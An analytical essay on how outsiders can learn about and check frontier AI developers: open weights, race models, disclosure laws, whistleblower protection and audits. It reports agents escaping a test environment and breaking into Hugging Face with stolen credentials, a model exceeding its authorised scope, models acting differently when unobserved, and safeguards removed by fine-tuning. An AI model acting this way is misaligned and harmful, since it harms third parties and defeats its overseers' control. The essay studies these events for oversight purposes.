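Releasing a model's weights spreads capability cheaply, because the recipients don't have to pay for the training. It also helps objectors directly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outside researchers can audit an open model for faults and compare its behaviour with the developer's claims. They can also study its internal workings, which an online interface usually doesn't allow. A researcher who has downloaded the model also has some protection, because the developer can't respond to an unwelcome finding by cutting off her access to it.

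The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. Z.AI has an interest in open release, but the framework openly describes the drawbacks. A developer can't recall the weights, see who is using them or make users install a correction. Users can remove the safeguards through fine-tuning, a short period of further training. Tse and colleagues add that running and modifying the largest open models still takes substantial computing power and skill, so they expect the danger at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

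Gomes replies that keeping weights private doesn't solve the fine-tuning problem. In one experiment he cites, researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to compromise the safeguards of a closed model with ten training examples, for under 20 cents. But OpenAI can monitor or shut down that service, and nobody can do the same for a model on thousands of private computers. Gomes also warns that restrictions push people towards channels that nobody supervises. His evidence for this is indirect, since it comes largely from chip smuggling and from employees who use AI tools their employers have banned.

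Releasing a model's weights can also remove a check that the developer might have applied. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the government can run them on isolated classified systems without negotiating a usage policy. If OpenAI later objected to how officials used the models, it could not withdraw them.

Open weights therefore improve an outsider's information, competence and protection, but only for the model the developer has released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a possible policy of releasing models up to some level of capability and keeping the most advanced ones closed. Outsiders would then be studying older models, as they often do now. If a developer did release its strongest model, an objector who proved it dangerous a week later would be too late to have it withdrawn.

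### A model of the race

More builders may also mean more competition to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how this could affect safety. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).

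The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, where *c* is its capability and *s* is its level of precaution, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

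Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway, it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

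*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*).

The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), falling to zero once μ reaches *en*. It rises with the number of teams, *n*, and their enmity, *e*. It falls as μ grows, because when μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risk. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. If every team knows every capability, the strongest always wins, and a close race is dangerous because the winner's safety level depends on its lead over the runner-up. With a lead of Δ, it chooses Δ/*e*, again up to 1, which is just low enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by cutting corners to overtake it.

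The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

Extra teams raise the risk in all three columns, but they can lower it when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. With *e* at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of a larger field is unlikely to be weak. The risk is never higher when teams know no one's capability, including their own, than in the other two cases. But when enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

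The model simplifies a great deal by assuming that all teams are equally hostile to one another, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that the teams settle into equilibrium at once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the scoring also implies that a disaster hurts every firm equally. The model also leaves out outsiders. If a regulator could hold every team to a safety level of at least 0.9, the risk could not exceed 10 per cent, whether there were two teams or five. The result is therefore an argument against adding builders to an unregulated race, but it doesn't establish how much harm they would do in a regulated one.

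In the paper, the danger comes from what teams know about one another, so the finding gives no reason to keep a developer's plans from an evaluator who reports in confidence. But publishing the evaluator's findings could reveal to a rival how close the race is.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The firms in their model can change speed at any time, and both face disaster if the leader gets too far ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate levels the firms may either race or hold back, and when the danger is high, racing is no longer stable. In the 2013 model, a team chooses once and can't respond afterward. Real developers make new decisions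 every month, so on this point the later model seems closer to their situation, though it has only two firms and also leaves out outsiders.

The effect of adding builders also depends on what they share. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Adding laboratories makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard at a given level of research stays the same. But if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

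Gan points out that real open releases fall short of this, since they come late, companies keep some research private and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The hazard in his model is loss of control over AI, so it leaves out misuse by people who download released systems. In his baseline, three competing laboratories pass through the most dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule would lengthen it to 69 months. These figures illustrate a scenario, since Gan took the 18 months from an outside forecast and adjusted the model until competing laboratories chose that speed.

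### One Western project or several

If extra teams make a race more dangerous, the safest number of teams might be one. Some people propose a single project that would merge Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine the idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note.

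A merger would end the race between Western companies. It might also make the models harder to steal, because the government could give the project its best protection and there would be one project to steal from instead of several companies. But a single project would be a more attractive target. China might respond by speeding up its own work, and American politicians who had created the project to beat China might find it harder to pause at a critical moment. Hadshar and Davidson are unsure whether a merger would intensify or ease the race between the United States and China.

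Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that power would become more concentrated under a single project. The race model includes the risk of disaster but not what a successful winner does to everyone else. When there are several projects, each has rivals with the skill and motive to expose its malpractice, and each must sell good products to survive. A single project would face neither pressure, and it would probably work more closely with the US government. Its founders could write checks and balances into its charter, but Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power. Outside objectors would also lose potential allies, because there would be no competing engineers to confirm that a complaint was technically sound.

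Their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they consider the question very uncertain. They would change their minds if several projects could not be secured, if regulation could not restrain the race between Western projects, or if someone designed a single project that could not abuse its position. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought it much higher could accept most of their reasoning and still prefer the merger.

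Hadshar and Davidson also suggest some intermediate designs. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share its models with competing companies that adapt and sell them. Or several developers could continue, but would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable system. The approval scheme is the better fit for outside objectors, since it keeps rival experts in business and creates a body that can refuse. (Forethought has also explored an AGI project run jointly by several governments.)

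### The unilateralist's curse

Extra builders can be a problem even if they are all careful and none of them wants to win. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider *n* actors who can each launch a project that would in fact do harm. All of them want to do good, but each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging the project to be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is

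1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that any one actor launches the project, is 16 per cent, then with four actors the chance that someone launches it is about half. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the larger the group, the more optimistic that actor is likely to be. This is partly offset because a good idea also needs only one actor to find it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that if a single state found a way to make AI reliably do what people intend, and shared it, others would probably adopt it.

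The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of *n* actors can block a project, the most pessimistic one decides, and a large group will block many projects that would have done good. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some of those vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect one member's mistaken view of the common good. A plan to give hundreds of cities a veto over every training run would have a severe version of this problem.

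*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all agents. People who know that others have the same power to act can correct for the curse by acting only when the case is unusually strong. Bostrom and colleagues make the same calculation, but they doubt that real people will do this and prefer shared discussion, deference to existing institutions or a majority vote.

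Who votes then affects the result. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to undertake a project only because they once judged it a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among those with the means would exclude these sceptics and lean towards going ahead. This matters for plans to check AI by adding builders. If only builders have a say, a university or government that decides frontier AI is too dangerous to build loses its say by acting on that judgement.

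*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* criticizes the advice to conform, citing the original paper's concession that history may not support it. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. The criticism is sound when applied to disclosure. A person who raises an alarm leaves the decision to others, so a mistaken alarm may waste little more than the time needed to answer it, whereas halting a project by mistake can do a great deal of harm. It therefore makes sense to let many people raise an objection alone but require some agreement before an objection halts a project, whatever the rules on who may seek a stop.

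### How many objectors should have to agree

Take five objectors, with invented error rates. Each wrongly objects to a safe project 5 per cent of the time and rightly objects to a dangerous one 60 per cent of the time, and their judgements are independent. If any one of them can stop a project, they stop a safe one with probability 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6 per cent, and a dangerous one with probability 1 − 0.4^5, or 99.0 per cent. Requiring two or three to agree changes the figures as follows:

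| Objectors who must agree | Safe projects stopped | Dangerous projects stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 91.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 68.3% |

Requiring two objectors rather than one to stop a project prevents nine-tenths of the false stops and still catches most of the dangerous projects. Whether this is worth it depends on how common dangerous projects are and how much harm they would do. If one project in ten is dangerous, the two-person rule does better unless missing a dangerous project is more than about 24 times as bad as stopping a safe one. People who fear that a single project could kill everyone will put the ratio far higher, and may reasonably prefer to let one objector stop a project.

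These figures depend heavily on the five objectors judging independently. Suppose that half the time all five rely on the same test report and so object or stay silent together. The rule requiring two objections then catches only 75.6 per cent of dangerous projects, down from 91.3, and stops 3.6 per cent of safe ones, up from 2.3. If they always relied on the same report, the five would do no better than one objector under any of the three rules. Bostrom and colleagues similarly say that majority voting corrects for bias only if individual biases are at least partly independent. Five evaluators who use the same benchmark, or who all trained at the same developer, may share a blind spot.

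Shared funding can do more damage, because it can affect what objectors are willing to report as well as what they believe. Suppose four of the five objectors need the developer's permission to study its models, and all four keep quiet when it threatens to withdraw that permission. Under the two-person rule, the fifth objector can't stop a project alone, however dangerous it is. If one objection were enough, the group would still catch 60 per cent of dangerous projects. A funder who opposes AI development could cause the opposite error by paying for four objections to a safe project. A rule that requires agreement therefore needs objectors with different sources of money and access, and someone has to check that the sources are different.

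## Finding out what a developer is doing

Even objectors with separate sources of money and access need something to judge. A developer's plans and test results start out inside the company, and outsiders see them only if the developer publishes them, a law forces it to, or someone else finds out and tells. Anyone who objects to frontier development needs to know four things:

- What the developer is training, on what scale, and when it expects to finish.
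- What the model can do, including the results of any tests for dangerous abilities and how the developer ran them.
- How the company uses the model internally, including who has access, which safeguards are switched on, and what the model may do without a person's approval.
- What has gone wrong, including near misses that harmed nobody.

Developers publish a fair amount about the abilities of the models they release, but much less about how they train models and use them internally.

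### What developers publish by choice

The major developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the company would then take. When they release a model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how they tested it and what they found. An objector can compare the two. If a developer promised in its framework to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, and the system card doesn't mention such a test, the objector can ask whether the developer ran it.

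This works only if the developer publishes a system card. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card, according to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*. For those weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Even a card published on time may not give outsiders enough information. Transformer quotes an independent analyst who couldn't work out from OpenAI's published tests whether o1-preview met the company's own definition of "high risk".

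The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures voluntary disclosure more broadly. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model and its release, and 36 its use and effects. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the information themselves for six that didn't.

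The average transparency score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36, so most of the companies an objector would care about were less open than the overall average suggests. xAI shared nothing about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

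The earlier rise to 58 and the fall since then partly reflect changes in method. In 2024 companies could earn points by submitting information they had never published, which explains much of that year's rise. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators for 2025 and made several existing ones harder to satisfy. They also scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time. But some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 and stopped doing so in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14.

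Companies did relatively well on publishing test results, but Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model solved a problem or recalled the answer from its training data. The index scores each company's flagship model, so a developer could earn a high score without disclosing a stronger model it hasn't released.

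### Models used only inside the company

Outsiders can find out least about internal deployment. When a company releases a model, customers complain about it, researchers probe it and rivals test it, so the company can't fully control what people learn. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that internal use produces none of this evidence. Regulators can't reliably determine which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

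Developers can have a model long before they release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The company finished another system, Voice Engine, in late 2022 and made it public only in early 2024. Apollo expects such delays to grow, because a developer may gain more from keeping a model that can do AI research to itself than from selling it. Developers still need sales to pay for their computing power, so they are unlikely to stop releasing models altogether. But a delay of a few months is enough to leave outsiders arguing about an older model than the one the developer has internally.

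An internal model may also be riskier than the version the public gets. For research, companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and they can let internal systems read private code or launch training runs. Apollo admitted in 2025 that much of its account of internal permissions was speculative, because no company had published the details. The events of July 2026 made its concern more concrete, because the OpenAI agents that broke into another company's servers were taking part in an internal test.

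A cancelled release can leave outsiders knowing even less. In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model still exists, and only OpenAI can say who or what is using it. Releasing it would have obliged the company to publish a report on it.

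Apollo recommends that developers write a system card before they deploy a model internally, and that they share the card with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Governments would learn more under this plan, but the public would learn little.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after a final round of amendments described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them.

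| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model released | Public report, including a summary of risk tests | Much the same | Detailed model report |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summary to the state, normally every three months | Much the same | Mainly a general safety framework |
| Incidents | Report to the state within 15 days | Report to the state within 72 hours | Duty to report serious incidents throughout a model's life |
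| Staff who report | Protects staff who work on critical safety risks | No protection in the act | Protects people who report breaches of the AI Act they learned of through work |

New York has adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for the fullest duties. In both states, developers above it must publish and follow a safety framework. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million for developers that break their own framework or make a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A researcher who finds that a developer skipped a promised test can therefore take the evidence to the Attorney General. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the bill text from the New York State Senate.

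The public learns much less about internal use. Under both laws, a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, so purely internal use triggers no public report. The state receives a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public can't obtain it through freedom-of-information requests. Developers in California can set a different reasonable schedule for these summaries, while those in New York need the regulator's agreement. Kwon and Casper add that neither law gives the state the underlying test data or an independent way to verify the summary. New York will also require large developers to file a statement of their owners and contacts, but it won't cover their internal systems.

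Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. An objector can at least see that something is missing and press the Attorney General to look at what was removed.

The definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Both states list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

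1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. (The laws set the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.)
3. A developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

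### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task, and they used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The exact dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

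| Date in 2026 | Event | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | OpenAI has not connected its agents with an attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | The public knows of the breach before OpenAI has identified its own part in it |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them | OpenAI knows the likely source |
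| Later in July | OpenAI reveals its agents' role and admits outside investigators to its offices for six days | The public knows the source, and a few outsiders see some of the records |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | The public learns that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part |

Hugging Face announced the breach four days before OpenAI found out that it was responsible. The public didn't learn the scale of the attack until 44 days after it ended. OpenAI deserves some credit for identifying its agents quickly once the breach was public and for letting outsiders examine the records. But Hugging Face is a technology company that was able to detect the intrusion and willing to announce it. A small business might have noticed nothing, or kept quiet to avoid alarming its customers. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised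 access linked to its systems, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), although a notice doesn't always mean that the agents reached confidential data.

SB 53 was in force throughout, but it's unclear whether the breach counted as a critical safety incident. The published accounts mention no deaths, injuries or losses near $1 billion. That leaves the law's fourth category, and lawyers could argue over whether the agents "deceived" OpenAI and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If the breach did qualify, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it to the state, counting from its discovery on 20 July. The state's first public summary of such reports is due in January 2027, with only anonymised, combined figures. The public therefore learned more, and sooner, from Hugging Face's announcement than it would have through SB 53.

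### What journalists find out

Reporters can reveal things that no law requires a developer to disclose, such as who is in charge of safety. In April 2025 a LinkedIn post revealed that the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, had left the job weeks earlier. The newsletter Obsolete reported the change in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, and noted that OpenAI published a new version of its safety framework shortly after being asked for comment. OpenAI had not publicly announced its removal of the team's previous head either.

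A leak can also show what a developer wants from legislators. In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would have stopped states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that the secrecy made it very hard for people inside or outside the company to object. After the draft leaked and critics attacked it, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it. If Congress passed such a law, outsiders could lose most of the state disclosures described above.

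Technical leaks are harder to use. On 1 September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Outsiders couldn't judge who was right without seeing the model's design, and OpenAI soon began looking for the source of the leak.

### What insiders risk by talking

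Staff know things that outsiders can learn only from them, and developers have reason to fear their disapproval. Wiblin thinks companies respond to public criticism partly because they worry about keeping and hiring talented people. David Robinson, a key figure on OpenAI's Safety Systems team, resigned in September 2026 and published an essay in The Atlantic criticising the company's "unimpeded optimism". Few people can afford to resign, so outsiders also depend on staff who speak up while keeping their jobs.

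SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their reports are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

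SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomes the channel and the required notices of employees' rights but criticizes the law overall. An engineer who doesn't work on safety has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports made to public authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists or independent evaluators.

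New York's act has no whistleblower section, so staff there depend on the state's general employment law. In the European Union, the 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. They can go straight to a public authority, and in some circumstances to the press, for example when the authority has failed to act. But the directive covers only breaches of law, so a worker who believes a lawful training run is reckless may have no protection.

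OpenAI's exit agreements show how a company can discourage disclosure without firing anyone. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, had refused to sign. Sam Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he was embarrassed by the provision. The company then released former staff from most of these promises. SB 53 now forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, but a promise not to criticise a company in the press might still be lawful.

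Developers can also put pressure on outsiders. In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised its plans to restructure. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena to his home demanding his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode supported. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics, and Encode denied that he funded it. A litigant may properly ask about such links, but a demand for messages about an unrelated bill is harder to justify. Even a group with nothing to hide must pay lawyers to respond, and employees may hesitate to write to a group whose messages the company could obtain.

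### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for mishandling sensitive information. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact with METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* reports that OpenAI had dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks in 2024.

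The three replied publicly on 8 October. In a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, without putting it in writing, that it fired him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about chain-of-thought monitoring. Many models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. Korbak feared that new designs would leave them without this tool.

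OpenAI answered the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The statement referred to a breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' letter, but didn't describe it. The company denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

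A later Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, traces the dismissals to the inquiry into the Astra leak. OpenAI's investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, of passing secrets to the press, and found that some of the researchers had exchanged disappearing messages with him on Signal. Greenblatt denies leaking anything. Balesni says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets from what he shared. An OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

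Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access to it, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

Wiblin thinks the reasons for the dismissals look like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person. The differences alone prove little, since three people can break three different rules. OpenAI was also investigating an actual news leak, and it had tolerated open criticism before. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* says Korbak once posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad he was allowed to say so. But OpenAI has produced no written finding that an independent person could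 check, and the public evidence doesn't establish why it dismissed the three researchers.

The effect on other staff depends less on OpenAI's motive. CNBC (2026) reports Balesni's claim that former colleagues now fear the company will search their phones for messages to outsiders. The claim is second-hand, and Balesni is a party to the dispute. But employees who can't tell which conversations led to the three dismissals have good reason to avoid any like them. SB 53 might protect a warning to a manager about unmonitorable models, if the danger was specific enough, but it doesn't cover a conversation with METR or Redwood. Korbak wants developers to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, which would help honest employees whichever side is right about the dismissals.

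### Signs that a channel has failed

An objector who hears nothing can't tell whether nothing has happened or the channel has stopped working. Some signs point to the second explanation:

| Channel | Warning signs |
|---|---|
| Frameworks and system cards | The developer publishes test results after the release, or loosens a threshold just before a model would cross it |
| Reports required by law | Redactions cover the results themselves, or the state's summary lists no incidents in a year when the press covered several |
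| Incident disclosure | Victims or reporters announce incidents before the developer does |
| Journalism | A developer disputes a technical story and nobody outside can check the facts |
| Insiders | Staff stop talking to outside evaluators, or the anonymous channel goes unused during a year of known problems |

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a developer may raise a threshold because its earlier tests were too crude. But when several signs appear together, an objector should give less weight to the company's silence.

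### The case for secrecy

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. An account of how someone defeated a model's safeguards can teach others to do it before the company has fixed the flaw. A spy who copies a model's weights has them for good. California's legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records law on the grounds that disclosure could endanger the public or hamper the response to an incident. Developers may also be more candid with regulators about near misses if their rivals can't read the reports. And news of how close competitors are can make a race more dangerous.

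Trade secrets are a weaker reason to keep the public uninformed, but a company that spends billions on research has a legitimate interest in keeping the results from its competitors. Employees who break real confidentiality rules can do serious damage, and a developer must be able to fire them.

These arguments justify hiding how a model works and how to attack it, but they give a developer much less reason to hide that a model exists, that an incident took place, or that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run. The developer can also share most secrets with a cleared inspector without making them public.

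A model's architecture, its basic internal design, is the hardest case. According to the Hindustan Times story, Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems but excludes architectures because it considers the risk of a leak too high. A rival could gain a great deal from such a leak. But the architecture helps determine whether people can read a model's reasoning, which was the dismissed researchers' concern. If only employees may see the design, outsiders have to take the developer's word that its models can still be monitored.

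## Testing a developer's claims from outside

A developer may claim that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, that its staff would notice if an AI agent misbehaved, or that it ran every test its safety framework promised. Outsiders who don't want to take the developer's word need someone to check these claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm safety claims or add evidence for them. Which claims an assessor can check depends mainly on what the developer lets the assessor see.

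### What each level of access can test

The lowest level of access is the public interface, where anyone can send requests to a released model and study the answers. This is enough to disprove some claims. If a developer says its model never explains how to make a nerve agent, one detailed explanation from the model would prove the claim false. Confirming a claim is much harder, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard blocked the answer.

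Testers can also miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of its runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent test runs is (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the model misbehaves at a rate of one in 10,000 runs, a tester who makes 10,000 runs has a 37 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Bringing that chance below 5 per cent takes about 30,000 runs. Developers run models at this scale. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face breach, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

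The calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use, which is becoming doubtful. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who wrote that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching.

An evaluator with deeper access can study versions of the model that customers never get. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought. An evaluator can use a version without the usual safeguards to learn what someone could do after defeating them, and can search the raw reasoning for signs of cheating. Researchers who can examine the model's internal computations may also find patterns that never appear in its answers. These methods reveal little about why the model acquired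 a particular habit.

An evaluator needs the training data and code to check whether the model was trained on test questions and whether the developer accidentally rewarded it for deceiving its testers.

To test claims about the company's own conduct, outsiders need access to its records and staff. An evaluator can use test logs to establish whether a promised test took place, and incident records to see what agents did during internal deployment. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from its Opus 4.6 model, so it could judge whether the redactions in the public version were justified. Staff can point out problems that are missing from the records. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;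 researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### How other industries arrange audits

Access is of limited use if the auditor has reason to be lenient with the company. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 audit schemes in fields including organic food, company accounts and nursing homes. They class ten as third-party audits, but in six of those the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. They warn that when the company also sets the scope and the access, and little happens afterwards, the audit may be no better than a self-audit.

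There is fairly strong evidence that inspectors are more lenient when the people they inspect choose and pay them. Car owners tend to choose lenient inspectors when they can, and they are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that has failed their car. Auditors also tend to be more lenient when they hope to sell a client other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from the energy company Enron, whose accounts overstated its profits by $1.5 billion.

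Familiarity can have a similar effect. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that inspectors were more lenient towards businesses they had inspected before. Some schemes therefore rotate auditors, but each new auditor has to rebuild the last one's knowledge of the company. Raji and colleagues find the evidence for compulsory rotation mixed. Rotation would be especially disruptive at a frontier developer, where an outsider may need weeks just to understand the internal systems.

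Companies can also control an audit through what they show the auditor. One study found that audits by PricewaterhouseCoopers had missed major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. Another found that patients in 205 English hospitals rated the hospitals cleaner during inspection periods. Announced visits are still useful for studying how an organisation works, but they give it time to prepare.

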